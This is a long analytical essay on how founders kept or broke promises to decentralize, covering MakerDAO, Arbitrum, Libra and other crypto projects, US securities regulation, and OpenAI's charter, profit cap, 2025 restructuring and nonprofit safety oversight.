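Some large holders disagreed, including the investment firm a16z, which opposed breaking up the organization. But in October 2022 about four fifths of the votes supported the plan, many of them from delegates aligned with Christensen. In 2024 MakerDAO renamed itself Sky and introduced the tokens USDS and SKY as successors to DAI and MKR.

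The new name was unpopular, and in November 2024 token holders voted on whether to go back to Maker. Roughly 80% of the votes were for keeping Sky, and nearly all of those came from four voters. Halaburda observes that a small number of MKR holders have often influenced the project's core decisions. The low turnout that makes this possible was one of Christensen's reasons for the plan.

#### Whether a vote can release the founder

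Christensen can fairly say he broke no promise. The foundation had promised to hand control to MKR holders and did so. The holders later used that control to adopt his plan, and they could have refused. Barring a community from hiring its founder would reduce its power. Companies sometimes bring back a founder, and few people would say the shareholders lost control by choosing to do it.

The argument depends on whose votes decided the outcome. Suppose a founder holds 35 votes and a plan to restore his authority passes 55 to 45 with his support. Without his votes it would have failed 45 to 20, so he has in effect released himself from his own promise. If he held only five votes, the plan would still have passed without them, and it would be much more reasonable to say that the community changed its mind. The distinction is less clear in practice, where delegates may support a founder because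 they agree with him, feel loyal to him or have borrowed tokens from him.

It also depends on who received the promise. DAI holders had been told that nobody controlled it, but holding DAI gave them no vote, so MKR holders could not consent on their behalf. The software's design helped, because nobody can change the contract that issues DAI. Voters can upgrade the USDS contract, so they could later add the power to freeze accounts. People who dislike that possibility can keep their DAI, although MKR voters, and SKY voters after them, still decide how well collateral backs it.

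MakerDAO therefore kept its pledge in 2021 and partly reversed it later, even though every step followed the rules. Token holders never gave Christensen an admin key, but he regained much of his control over the project's direction through his remaining tokens and reputation.

Christensen presented the new concentration of power as temporary. Sky now has a long rulebook, the Atlas, which its community expects to become unchangeable once it is good enough. Nobody has set a date for that or named anyone to decide when the Atlas is good enough, so this second promise to decentralize is vaguer than the first.

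### Arbitrum's first vote

Arbitrum is a rollup developed by Offchain Labs, and its founders ran into trouble within days of handing over control. On March 23, 2023, its new foundation distributed a token, ARB, that was supposed to put a DAO in charge of the network. The published plan allocated 42.78% of the 10 billion tokens to the DAO's treasury, about 27% to the team and advisors, 17.5% to investors, and most of the rest to users.

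The DAO's first proposal, AIP-1, put a long list of arrangements to a single vote. One of them gave the Arbitrum Foundation 750 million ARB (then worth close to $1 billion) from the DAO's share for running costs and grants. Voters objected to the amount and the lack of a detailed budget. The vote was already going against the proposal when they learned that the foundation, without waiting for the result, had lent 40 million ARB to a trading firm and sold another 10 million to pay its bills.

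The foundation said AIP-1 was meant to ratify decisions it had already made. It described a chicken-and-egg problem, in which somebody has to choose the first rules, hire staff and pay lawyers before a DAO exists to approve any of it. Every new organization faces this problem, and it would have justified a modest startup sum. It poorly justifies setting aside 7.5% of all tokens, which the foundation could have disclosed in the plan it published before the launch. There was also little reason to hold a vote if it could not stop the payment.

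More than three quarters of the votes went against AIP-1. The Arbitrum Foundation had acted first and then treated the vote as a formality. Most founders can get around a pledge this way, because they write the first rules and control the money until the handover is complete. It only partly worked here, because the foundation needed the goodwill of the people it had just put in charge.

The foundation divided the package into separate proposals. One put the remaining 700 million ARB on a four-year release schedule, about 175 million a year, and committed the foundation to publishing a budget and regular reports. Another reduced the number of tokens needed to make a proposal from 5 million to 1 million. Both passed almost unanimously. In September 2023, token holders began to elect the network's 12-member security council. Half of the seats come up for election every six months.

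The foundation kept the tokens, however. A critic proposed that it return the 700 million ARB to the DAO and then apply for a budget, but about 84% of the votes were against. Many voters probably saw no point in leaving the foundation without funds after it had agreed to the new conditions. Still, the foundation had a strong advantage from the start, because it had obtained the tokens without having to win a vote and its critics needed to win one to get them back.

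Among these five cases, Arbitrum's founders came closest to losing a vote and then complying. They did not undo the transfers they had already made, but they accepted limits they had not wanted at first. The voters had unusual advantages. The sum was large and easy to understand, the blockchain showed where the tokens had gone, and the dispute came when thousands of new holders were paying attention.

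### Libra's promise to open its network

Aave, Optimism, MakerDAO and Arbitrum all transferred some power before the disputes began, but Libra never transferred any. Facebook announced it in June 2019 as a digital currency for billions of people, backed by a reserve of bank deposits and government debt. An association in Geneva would govern it. The association had 28 founding members, including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Uber, and planned to recruit about 100. Companies that joined would each invest at least $10 million and run the computers that kept the ledger. A cap on votes was meant to stop any company, including Facebook, from dominating.

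Only approved members could run the network at first. The white paper said that Libra aimed to become permissionless, meaning that anyone who met the technical requirements could help run it, as on Ethereum. The transition would begin within five years of the public launch. The founders did not want to start with an open network because they believed no existing one could serve billions of people reliably and securely.

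This promise was fairly specific for a decentralization pledge because it set a deadline. But the deadline applied only to starting the transition, and the five years would not begin until Libra launched. No outside body could enforce the promise, and the association could rewrite the white paper at any time.

The Libra Association gave up its plan for an open network in a new white paper in April 2020. Politicians and central banks in several countries had attacked the project, and PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and other members had left in October 2019. Regulators had worried that unknown parties might take control of an open network and remove its safeguards against money laundering, and the association said it had listened to them. In place of the open network, it offered to admit new members through a public application process and to let companies compete to provide services. This was a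 much weaker commitment, because the original members would decide who met the criteria.

The regulators' concern was legitimate. A payment network of that size could have moved large sums for criminals, and an open one would have been harder to police. Facebook and its partners also had little choice, because they could not launch without permission. But they knew in 2019 that banks and payment companies must check who their customers are, and they used the promise of openness to answer critics who feared a private currency under Facebook's control. When regulators demanded the opposite, the association sided with them, since they could stop the project.

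Libra lost very little by breaking its promise. It had no users yet, so nobody had deposited money expecting an open network, and the people who would have benefited most could not organize to defend the promise. The theory of commitment suggests that founders should find a promise easier to accept before launch, but they should also find it easier to abandon until other people have something at stake. Aave Labs had to take its critics more seriously because token holders could vote on its budget and firms that the DAO relied on could leave.

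The Libra Association dropped the promise, but the project still failed. The association renamed the project Diem in December 2020 and moved its main operations from Switzerland to the United States in 2021, but never launched a currency. In January 2022 it sold its assets to the American bank Silvergate for about $180 million. Its chief executive, Stuart Levey, said that federal regulators had made clear the project could not go ahead.

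The association had published its software for anyone to use and could not take that back. Former Facebook employees built on the work to start two new blockchains, Aptos in 2022 and Sui in 2023. Both let outsiders help run the network if they deposit a large enough amount of its tokens.

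## Why some pledges held and others did not

The companies behind Libra dropped their promise by publishing a new white paper, while Uniswap's founders could not take back the exchange contracts even if every token holder agreed. The other seven projects fall between these two. The table compares all nine, and its entries on competition are rough judgments.

| Project | What the founders' side kept | Could they undo the handover? | Money at stake | Competition | Who could block a reversal | Outcome |
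|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | Reputation, the foundation's money | Only if most of the network switched software | About $50 million in the 2016 theft | Weak in 2016 | Client teams and the people running the computers | Kept, though the founders remain influential |
| Uniswap | About 40% of tokens, the name, the developers | Exchange contracts: no. Fees and treasury: by token vote | Over $1 billion a year in trading fees | Strong | Nobody needs to for the contracts; token holders for the rest | Kept for the contracts, less secure for community leadership |
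| ENS | Many votes, the development company | By token vote | An endowment of about $65 million, and other funds | Limited | Token holders, but one founder had half the active votes | Kept mainly in form |
| Yearn | Reputation | By token vote | Fees on users' deposits | Strong | Token holders | Kept after the founder left |
| Aave | Website, name, developers | Contracts: by token vote. Website: never transferred | $12–24 million a year in swap fees | Moderate | Token holders for the contracts, nobody for the website | Kept to the letter, but the company used a gap |
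| Optimism | Main treasury, developers, 36% of tokens | Yes, at the start of a season | Control of spending | Strong | Nobody directly, though voters could remove the foundation's director | Partly reversed |
| MakerDAO | The founder's own tokens and reputation | By token vote | Income from the loans behind DAI | Strong | Token holders, including the founder | Kept in 2021, partly reversed later |
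| Arbitrum | 750 million tokens, developers | By token vote | Tokens worth nearly $1 billion | Strong | Token holders | Foundation acted first, then accepted limits |
| Libra | Everything | Yes, by rewriting the plan | No revenue before launch | Weak; regulators were the obstacle | Nobody outside the association, except regulators | Dropped |

Income does not explain which pledges held. Uniswap had the largest yearly income, and its developers still could not change its contracts, while Libra had no income and broke its promise completely. Competition does not explain it either. Arbitrum and Optimism sell nearly the same service to the same customers, but Arbitrum's foundation accepted new limits and Optimism's founders took powers back. That comparison is imperfect, because Arbitrum's dispute came in 2023, before the market for such networks became as crowded as it was when Optimism's founders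 acted.

### Five possible explanations

A pledge to give up a power holds almost by definition if the transfer is irreversible, as it was with Uniswap's exchange contracts. But making that transfer irreversible did not protect Uniswap's other transfers of power. Uniswap Labs took over most of the foundation's work in 2025 without changing the exchange contracts. A handover can also last without being irreversible. After Andre Cronje left Yearn, its token holders could have voted to put a single company in charge, but more than three years later they had not done so.

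Perhaps founders keep their pledges when they have no asset left to bargain with. The cases of Aave Labs and Uniswap Labs support this idea. Each company had kept a website, and later gave up the fees from it in exchange for a budget. Token holders in both projects therefore had to pay to get something the original pledge had left out.

MakerDAO doesn't fit this pattern. Its foundation had dissolved, so Rune Christensen came back without a company's assets, but his own tokens and reputation were enough for him to regain influence. Founders can't hand over their reputations, so no handover can completely remove their means of returning.

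A handover may also need an organized group with a reason to defend it. Arbitrum's token holders had a reason in 2023 because the foundation was spending tokens they regarded as theirs, and they rejected its plan within days. Yet at MakerDAO, the investment firm a16z had money, expertise and a large holding, and still failed to stop Christensen's plan. Libra's members were also organized, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal could have insisted on an open network. But they had little to gain from one, and they left when politicians attacked the project.

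Walden's playbook would suggest that maturity explains the difference. Optimism fits this explanation, since the network shared control of its strategy before it had one that worked. Yearn is a clear exception, because Cronje handed it over while he was still testing the software on its users, and the handover lasted. MakerDAO is an exception in the other direction, because DAI had been running for years when the foundation dissolved. The explanation is also circular if the only evidence that a project was mature enough to run without its founders is that it did.

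Founders' sincerity when they make a promise is weak evidence of what they will do years later. Cronje reserved no tokens for himself, which suggests that he meant what he said about decentralization, and Yearn's pledge held. Optimism's founders also looked sincere, but they took powers back. The Arbitrum Foundation started spending before the vote but later complied with conditions it had not wanted.

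In four cases, a token vote could hand power back to the founders, but the founders differed in how many active votes they could count on. At Yearn the founder had reserved none, and at Arbitrum the foundation lost a vote by more than three to one. At ENS one founder had half the delegated votes, and at MakerDAO many of the votes for the founder's plan came from delegates aligned with him. The handovers at Yearn and Arbitrum fared better than those at ENS and MakerDAO. Founders can more easily use a token vote to escape a pledge when they already have the votes than when they must persuade strangers.

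Across all nine, pledges tended to hold best when the founders could reverse them only with the consent of people who stood to lose by giving it. Uniswap's contracts are the extreme case, because nobody's consent would be enough to reverse them.

#### How far nine cases can go

Nine cases are too few to prove this. Five yes-or-no explanations can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations never appear in the table. Explanations can also match outcomes by luck. If the yes-or-no values were assigned by coin toss, any given explanation would have about a 9% chance of matching at least seven of the nine outcomes, and there would be about a 38% chance that at least one of the five did.

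The causes also tend to occur together, so nobody can tell from cases like Uniswap and Libra which one mattered most. Uniswap had unchangeable contracts, a product that already worked and a fairly simple task, and any of these might have kept its founders from interfering. Libra had no users, no completed transfer and hostile regulators.

Researchers and journalists also chose which projects to document. Six of the nine appear in BlockchainGov's handbook, which covers only projects that at least began a handover. The law firm Davis Polk estimates that roughly 10,000 crypto assets exist. Many of their founders never promised decentralization, but many others did and then ran out of money or interest, leaving no dispute to write about. If those abandoned projects had the same safeguards as Yearn or Uniswap, the safeguards are less effective than they appear from these nine cases.

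### How securities law rewarded appearances

Founders gained a legal motive to decentralize in 2017 and 2018. In July 2017 the SEC found that The DAO, the fund whose collapse split Ethereum, had offered its tokens as securities. In June 2018 William Hinman, who headed the SEC division that oversees companies' share offerings, said in a speech that sales of ether at the time were not securities transactions. He added that a token might fall outside securities law once its network was "sufficiently decentralized", meaning that buyers no longer relied on a central group's work.

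Hinman was giving his own view, which the SEC had not adopted as a rule, but founders treated it as guidance. Walden's playbook for a16z used Hinman's phrase, describing its last stage as the end of "the journey to sufficient decentralization".

Regulators and other outsiders can check formal control much more easily than effective control. Suppose escaping registration is worth 10 to a founder, setting up a foundation and distributing tokens costs 2, and effective control is worth 30. The founder gains 8 by changing the structure while keeping effective control, but loses 22 by also giving up that control. The law then gives the founder a reason to create the outward form of decentralization but no reason to go further.

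Legal risk may have kept Uniswap Labs and the Uniswap Foundation apart. According to BlockchainGov, the SEC investigated Uniswap Labs over matters that included the UNI token, and closed its investigations in early 2025. Before the end of that year, the company was proposing to take over the foundation's work. The timing fits the legal explanation, but competition and the wish to start collecting fees could also explain it.

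#### The search for a legal test

Hinman's phrase gave no way to measure decentralization, and officials and lawmakers have been trying to supply one since. In 2020 SEC commissioner Hester Peirce suggested a grace period in which developers could distribute tokens without registering them. If the network had become decentralized or functional by the end of that period, the tokens might not be subject to securities law.

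The CLARITY Act would write a structural test into law. Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary of the bill, describes a procedure for certifying "mature blockchain systems". Certification would move a token from the SEC's supervision to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's. The version that the House passed in July 2025 used 20% of a token's supply as one of its limits on insiders. A numerical limit is easy to check, but it can miss effective control. In the median DAO, the voters on a decision represent about 4% of all tokens, so a founder with 19% could stay under the limit and still outvote everyone else several times over.

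The SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) records that companies that advised the agency disagreed about whether decentralization can serve as a legal test. The trading firm Jump Crypto argued that a token fails the Howey test when nobody has unilateral control over the software. Ripple replied that decentralization is "not a binary state" and that relying on it would create too much uncertainty. Ripple owns a large share of the token XRP, so a test based on ownership might count against it, but its objection is consistent with researchers' difficulty in measuring control.

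The CLARITY Act will probably not become law in its present form. In September it fell 11 votes short of the 60 needed for the Senate to take it up. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, reported in mid-November that the bill will die if it has not passed by January 3, 2027, and judged passage by then unlikely. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and some in the House are discussing a broader bill for the new Congress.

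#### From structure to promises

In an interpretation issued on March 17, 2026, the SEC placed less weight on how decentralized a network is and more on what the issuer promised buyers, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It lists ether and 15 other tokens as examples of "digital commodities", which are not securities in themselves. A sale can still fall under securities law if the seller promises important work that buyers expect to profit from. That law stops applying to the token once the seller has done the work, or once buyers can no longer reasonably expect the seller to do it.

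The rules that the SEC proposed in August would let issuers certify for themselves that they had completed or permanently stopped their promised work. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026) explains that an issuer would do this by filing a form, which would take effect without a review by SEC staff. An issuer that had promised decentralization would be held to its own definition of the word. Maintaining, securing and improving a working network would not count as essential work, so a founding company could go on doing all three.

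This approach removes much of the reason to set up an empty foundation or to hand over control, and it makes vague or modest promises safer than ambitious ones. Pillsbury points out that well-known founders might promise nothing while investors rely on their past record. An issuer could even qualify by permanently abandoning its promise.

The proposal would still improve on the playbook in one way, by setting a deadline. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, issuers using the exemption for small projects would have to certify that they intend to finish their promised work within four years. A founder who had defined decentralization precisely could not truthfully certify that the project was decentralized until it met that definition. The SEC could challenge a false certification, and investors could still sue. But Davis Polk expects it will often be hard to compile everything an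 issuer has promised and to decide whether each promise has been fulfilled or abandoned. The SEC took comments until October 20, 2026, and must still vote before the rules can take effect.

### The case for returning to central direction

If founders decentralized partly to satisfy a regulator, some may have given voters decisions that voters were poorly equipped to make. Taking those decisions back could then benefit users. Even BlockchainGov, which wants communities to own more projects, admits that DAOs have tended to be "chaotic, draining and vulnerable to capture".

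Low turnout is a reasonable response to voters' incentives. If the right decision is worth $10 million to all token holders together, someone with 0.001% of the tokens would gain $100 from it. If that person's vote has one chance in a thousand of changing the result, voting is worth 10 cents to them, far less than the time it takes to read the proposal. Encouraging participation will not change this calculation much. Decisions therefore fall to a few large holders and paid delegates, whom users may not know and cannot dismiss. Putting a named company in charge, with a budget and published goals, could make it clearer who is responsible.

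Votes are also slow, which can be expensive in an emergency. In September 2021 Compound's token holders approved an upgrade with a bug that paid some users tens of millions of dollars' worth of COMP tokens they had not earned. The founders had given up the admin key, so any correction had to go through a vote and a delay lasting about a week. The delay also protects users from hostile changes, so Compound could not simply have abolished it. But a company with a narrow emergency power could have stopped the payments.

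Slow decision-making is also a disadvantage in ordinary competition. A project that puts its decisions to a vote may improve more slowly than its rivals and lose its users to companies that never offered them a vote. Those users would then have less control than if the project had returned some power to its founders and survived.

Token holders may not represent users. Uniswap's holders voted to take a share of the trading fees from the people who supply the exchange with funds. A company that depends on attracting customers might have been more reluctant, though it could also have raised fees. When token holders and users have different interests, returning power to a company does not necessarily leave users worse off.

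Halaburda fears that dominant players will use their position to extract money from everyone else, citing Malik and colleagues (2022), who show how large miners can drive up transaction fees. Miners are the businesses that add blocks to blockchains such as Bitcoin. Mining differs from running a lending service or an exchange, but a founding company with no close rivals could raise fees in the same way.

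Some of these problems have remedies that leave voters in charge. One that Halaburda mentions is quadratic voting, which gives large holders less weight. In a common version, the number of votes is the square root of the number of tokens:

v = √t

If votes equal the square root of tokens held, someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes, only ten times as many as someone with 100 tokens. But a holder who divides the 10,000 tokens among 100 accounts has 10 votes in each, or 1,000 in total. The method works only if a project can limit each person to one account, which most blockchains cannot do without checking identities. It also does not address slow decisions or the small value of a single vote.

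Walden's advice to be open about who is in charge applies to established projects too. By that standard, it was more honest for Optimism to return to its founding company than to keep an assembly whose decisions nobody followed.

Still, the founders who say that central direction will serve users better are usually the ones who will be in charge. Their argument is plausible for both Optimism and MakerDAO, but there is little evidence that central direction worked. Optimism's change is too recent to show whether a company can win back lost business. MakerDAO's change is older, but its most visible result was a new name that many users disliked.

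The risk to users depends on what the company controls and for how long. Uniswap Labs can direct new products but cannot touch anyone's deposits, so traders lose little if its plans are bad. People who hold MakerDAO's newer currency, USDS, face more risk because voters can change its contract. Aave Labs has to return to the voters for its next budget, while Optimism's founding company has no such deadline.

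## Promises the promiser can rewrite: OpenAI's charter, profit cap and nonprofit control

When Aave Labs and Optimism's founders changed course, token holders could at least use their votes to resist. OpenAI promised to benefit all of humanity, but the public has no vote in its decisions. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. It had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors, so the same few people made the organization's promises, interpreted them and could rewrite them.

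### The promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its most unusual promise was to stop competing with, and start helping, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The promise addressed the danger that developers would race to build AGI and neglect safety. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

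Keeping this promise might require OpenAI to abandon its main business just as AGI was about to become valuable. Yet the charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival had the right values, took safety seriously and was close to success, and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to carry on could dispute each point. The promise also applied only if the rival got close before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could keep racing if it considered itself level with its competitors.

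It is hard to find anyone who could have enforced the clause. A rival had no contract with OpenAI. The charter declares that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first). *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares this declaration with similar claims by Google DeepMind and Anthropic to benefit humanity. But ordinary people cannot usually sue a charity for neglecting them. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the state Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). An attorney general can hold a nonprofit to its legal purpose, but it is much less clear that this covers a promise to help a competitor, which appeared only in a statement of principles.

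The charter gained some legal force in 2019, when OpenAI began taking outside investment. Investors and employees agreed in writing that OpenAI's obligation to the charter came before their financial interests. An investor who lost money because OpenAI had helped a rival would therefore have had a weak case. These agreements made it safer for OpenAI to keep its promise, but they gave nobody an obvious way to enforce it.

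### A cap that costs nothing until success is very large

OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than it expected to raise as a charity, so it took investment through a new for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit's board controlled. OpenAI (2019) capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

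TechCrunch pointed out how high this limit was. Someone who invested $10 million could earn $1 billion before the cap had any effect. If I is the investment, m the cap multiple and R what the stake would earn without a cap, then:

Investor receives: min(R, mI)

Nonprofit receives: max(0, R − mI)

For an investment of $10 million and a cap of 100, this gives:

| Stake would earn | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
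|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

The last column also shows what the investor would gain if OpenAI removed the cap. Suppose that in 2019 the investor thought the stake had a 1 in 10,000 chance of earning $10 billion and would otherwise earn less than the cap. The cap would then lower the investor's expected return by $900,000, a modest price for a promising investment. If the stake did earn $10 billion, removing the cap would be worth $9 billion. An investor could therefore sincerely accept the cap at the start and have a very strong reason to oppose it later.

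OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that without a profit cap, the company might try to capture unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. That is a good reason to have a cap, but a cap weakens this incentive only while investors believe it will last. If they expect OpenAI to lift it once it starts to limit their returns, they have the same reason to push for growth as any other investors.

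The 2019 rules made the cap harder to remove in one respect. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. But OpenAI announced that it "may update our implementation as the world changes", so it had committed to the mission but not to this way of protecting it.

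OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor. Altman said in 2021 that it was in "single digits now", apparently meaning for new investments. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 reports by The Information and The Economist that the caps would rise 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. If those increases compounded, the $1 billion limit in the example would reach about $6.2 billion after ten years. An investor still below the limit in 2025 whose stake then grew by less than 20% a year would never reach it. OpenAI could therefore have kept a formal cap indefinitely without reducing most investors' returns.

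### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, complaining that he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Olson, 2026, *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*). They needed no one's permission, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board.

Microsoft had the means to employ OpenAI's staff. Within three days of Altman's dismissal, it had offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. The signers included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman was chief executive again within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

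The directors had formal control throughout, and could lawfully have refused to take Altman back. But OpenAI's value lay mostly in employees who could resign and technology that Microsoft already had a license to use. The employees also had a financial reason to want the crisis over, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the directors had held out, they might have been protecting the mission of an almost empty company while its former employees did the same work at Microsoft.

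The directors may also have lost because they handled the dismissal badly. They gave employees little explanation. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI found that they had acted within their authority but hastily, without a full inquiry or any warning to important partners, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. More of the staff might have accepted the dismissal if the directors had prepared and explained it. One crisis is not enough to determine how much was due to their mistakes and how much to the structure, but it shows that a board responsible for protecting a mission can use its most important power lawfully and still have to reverse itself within a week.

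Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Olson, a columnist, thinks Altman is unlikely to be dismissed again and says the current directors put more pressure on the company to deliver returns.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, investors reportedly balked at nonprofit control after the directors briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and in 2024 OpenAI began planning to end that control. Those who invested $6.6 billion that October could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years, so OpenAI had in effect attached a financial penalty to keeping its earlier promise.

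In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and do charitable work, but no longer run the business. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit organizations and former OpenAI employees, objected that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build AGI, and that a for-profit company could not be trusted to put that purpose first. The letter was addressed to attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, who could challenge the plan in court.

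On May 5, 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. It did not concede that the plan was unlawful. In a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI (2025) said that it was complying with all its legal obligations and that its critics' arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

This is the clearest case of anyone making OpenAI keep a promise it wanted to drop. Its board had been willing to hand over control, and the employees had shown in 2023 that they would side with management. The two officials who stopped it owned no shares and did not depend on OpenAI for their jobs. But they preserved only part of what OpenAI had promised in 2019. The nonprofit kept control, but investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their profits.

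LAist reported that Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, had asked for OpenAI's charitable assets to go to an independent organization, as happened when the health insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company. An independent foundation would have had no reason to protect OpenAI's management, but it would also have had no direct control over how the company developed AI unless the settlement had given it votes as well as money.

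### The October 2025 terms

The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, and Microsoft received about 27%. The Foundation will also get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

By then the profit cap had begun to matter. Without dilution by later investors, a stake bought when OpenAI was worth $3 billion would have grown a hundredfold once the company was worth $300 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at that amount in March 2025, seven months before it removed the cap.

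Swapping the cap for shares left the Foundation better off if OpenAI does fairly well and worse off if it does extraordinarily well. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take the first $500 billion (an invented figure, since the total is not public). If the company eventually paid out $300 billion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the caps, while a 26% share would bring it $78 billion. The two arrangements would pay it the same amount at about $676 billion. At $10 trillion, it would have received $9.5 trillion under the caps, but would get $2.6 trillion from its 26%, plus whatever the additional shares are worth. Shares make sense for a charity that wants to start spending soon. But OpenAI adopted the cap for the case in which AI makes a few people enormously rich, and in that case the public loses most of what it was promised.

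#### Class N shares

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors while it holds this stock. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the stated mission, sell material assets or, with narrow exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. Catherine Bracy, who campaigned for state intervention, notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the Foundation would keep control of the board even if it sold its entire 26%, and thinks the Securities and Exchange Commission should look into this. New investors therefore cannot outvote the Foundation just by buying more of the company.

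However, the memorandum allows the Foundation's own directors to give up that control by relinquishing the Class N stock. They must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in the Class N rights. The notice gives the attorney general time to prepare a lawsuit but no power to veto the decision. The memorandum also leaves a small gap by describing the Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors as "sole" but not its power to remove them. It therefore does not rule out removal by other shareholders.

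#### The safety conditions

On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law, under which directors must weigh both. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require changes to a model or stop its release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot serve on the company's board but may attend its meetings.

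The committee's right to approve the company's safety decisions comes from a contract between the Foundation and the company. The two can amend it without the attorney general's consent, though they must promptly send him any material amendment and warn him before materially changing the committee's authority. The committee's power also depends on what counts as a "safety and security" issue. Launching a product early to keep up with a rival is a commercial decision that also affects safety, and the memorandum has no rule for classifying such decisions.

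Either side can take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement on its own. Both terms are improvements on a charter that nobody could enforce. But the agreement sets no penalty for a breach, and California had its own interests in the deal. The memorandum begins with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that promise alongside safety and the proper use of charitable assets. A state that wants to keep a large employer may hesitate to punish it, though Bonta took OpenAI to court a year later.

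Opponents of the restructuring were divided between relief and disappointment. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to the charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, mainly because of the safety conditions.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promises himself. He had given the nonprofit tens of millions of dollars and left its board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose he had funded. He also asked California's attorney general for relator status, which would have let him sue on the public's behalf. The attorney general refused, and OpenAI notified the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

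In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late. The verdict ended the trial in OpenAI's favor without deciding whether its founders had made Musk a binding promise or whether building a for-profit business had broken it. The attorneys general were not suing in that case, so the verdict does not settle what they could claim on behalf of the public.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for people relying on a promise about the distant future. OpenAI changed its structure in steps, and it could have answered a donor who objected in 2019 by pointing to the profit cap and the nonprofit's control. By the time both had changed or come under threat, much of the conduct Musk complained of was years old. A company that gradually retreats from a promise may therefore face its strongest critics only after their deadline to sue has passed.

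The trial did bring out evidence that would otherwise have stayed private. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He recalled no resistance. This is the best public evidence that the nonprofit's power works in practice. It would be stronger if OpenAI's managers had opposed a delay and complied anyway, because an unopposed delay doesn't show who would win a dispute.

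Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the PBC, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation was never meant to do. His description was still odd, because the Foundation's main remaining power is to overrule the PBC on safety.

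### The first year under the agreements

The table shows how the main conditions stood in the fall of 2026. It draws on two critical assessments: Not For Private Gain's September review and the *OpenAI Report Card* from October. Both groups opposed the restructuring, so their facts are more useful than their grades.

| Condition | Position |
|---|---|
| Foundation appoints the company's directors | Met, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards |
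| Second director who serves only the Foundation, within a year | Met on September 9, 2026 |
| Safety committee can delay or stop releases | Met, with two formal delays |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Disputed since the July 2026 cyberattack |
| Company provides the staff and resources the Foundation needs | Unclear; no known staff for overseeing the company |
| Public report on the mission at least once a year | None by September 2026 |
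| Notice before changing the mission or control | No known change that required it |

The overlap between the boards matters more than the number of conditions OpenAI has met. When the Foundation appoints the company's directors, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are largely appointing themselves. As Foundation directors they owe a duty to the mission, but as company directors they must also consider investors, except on safety. The memorandum requires annual training on these duties, which may remind them of the difference but gives them no new reason to act on it.

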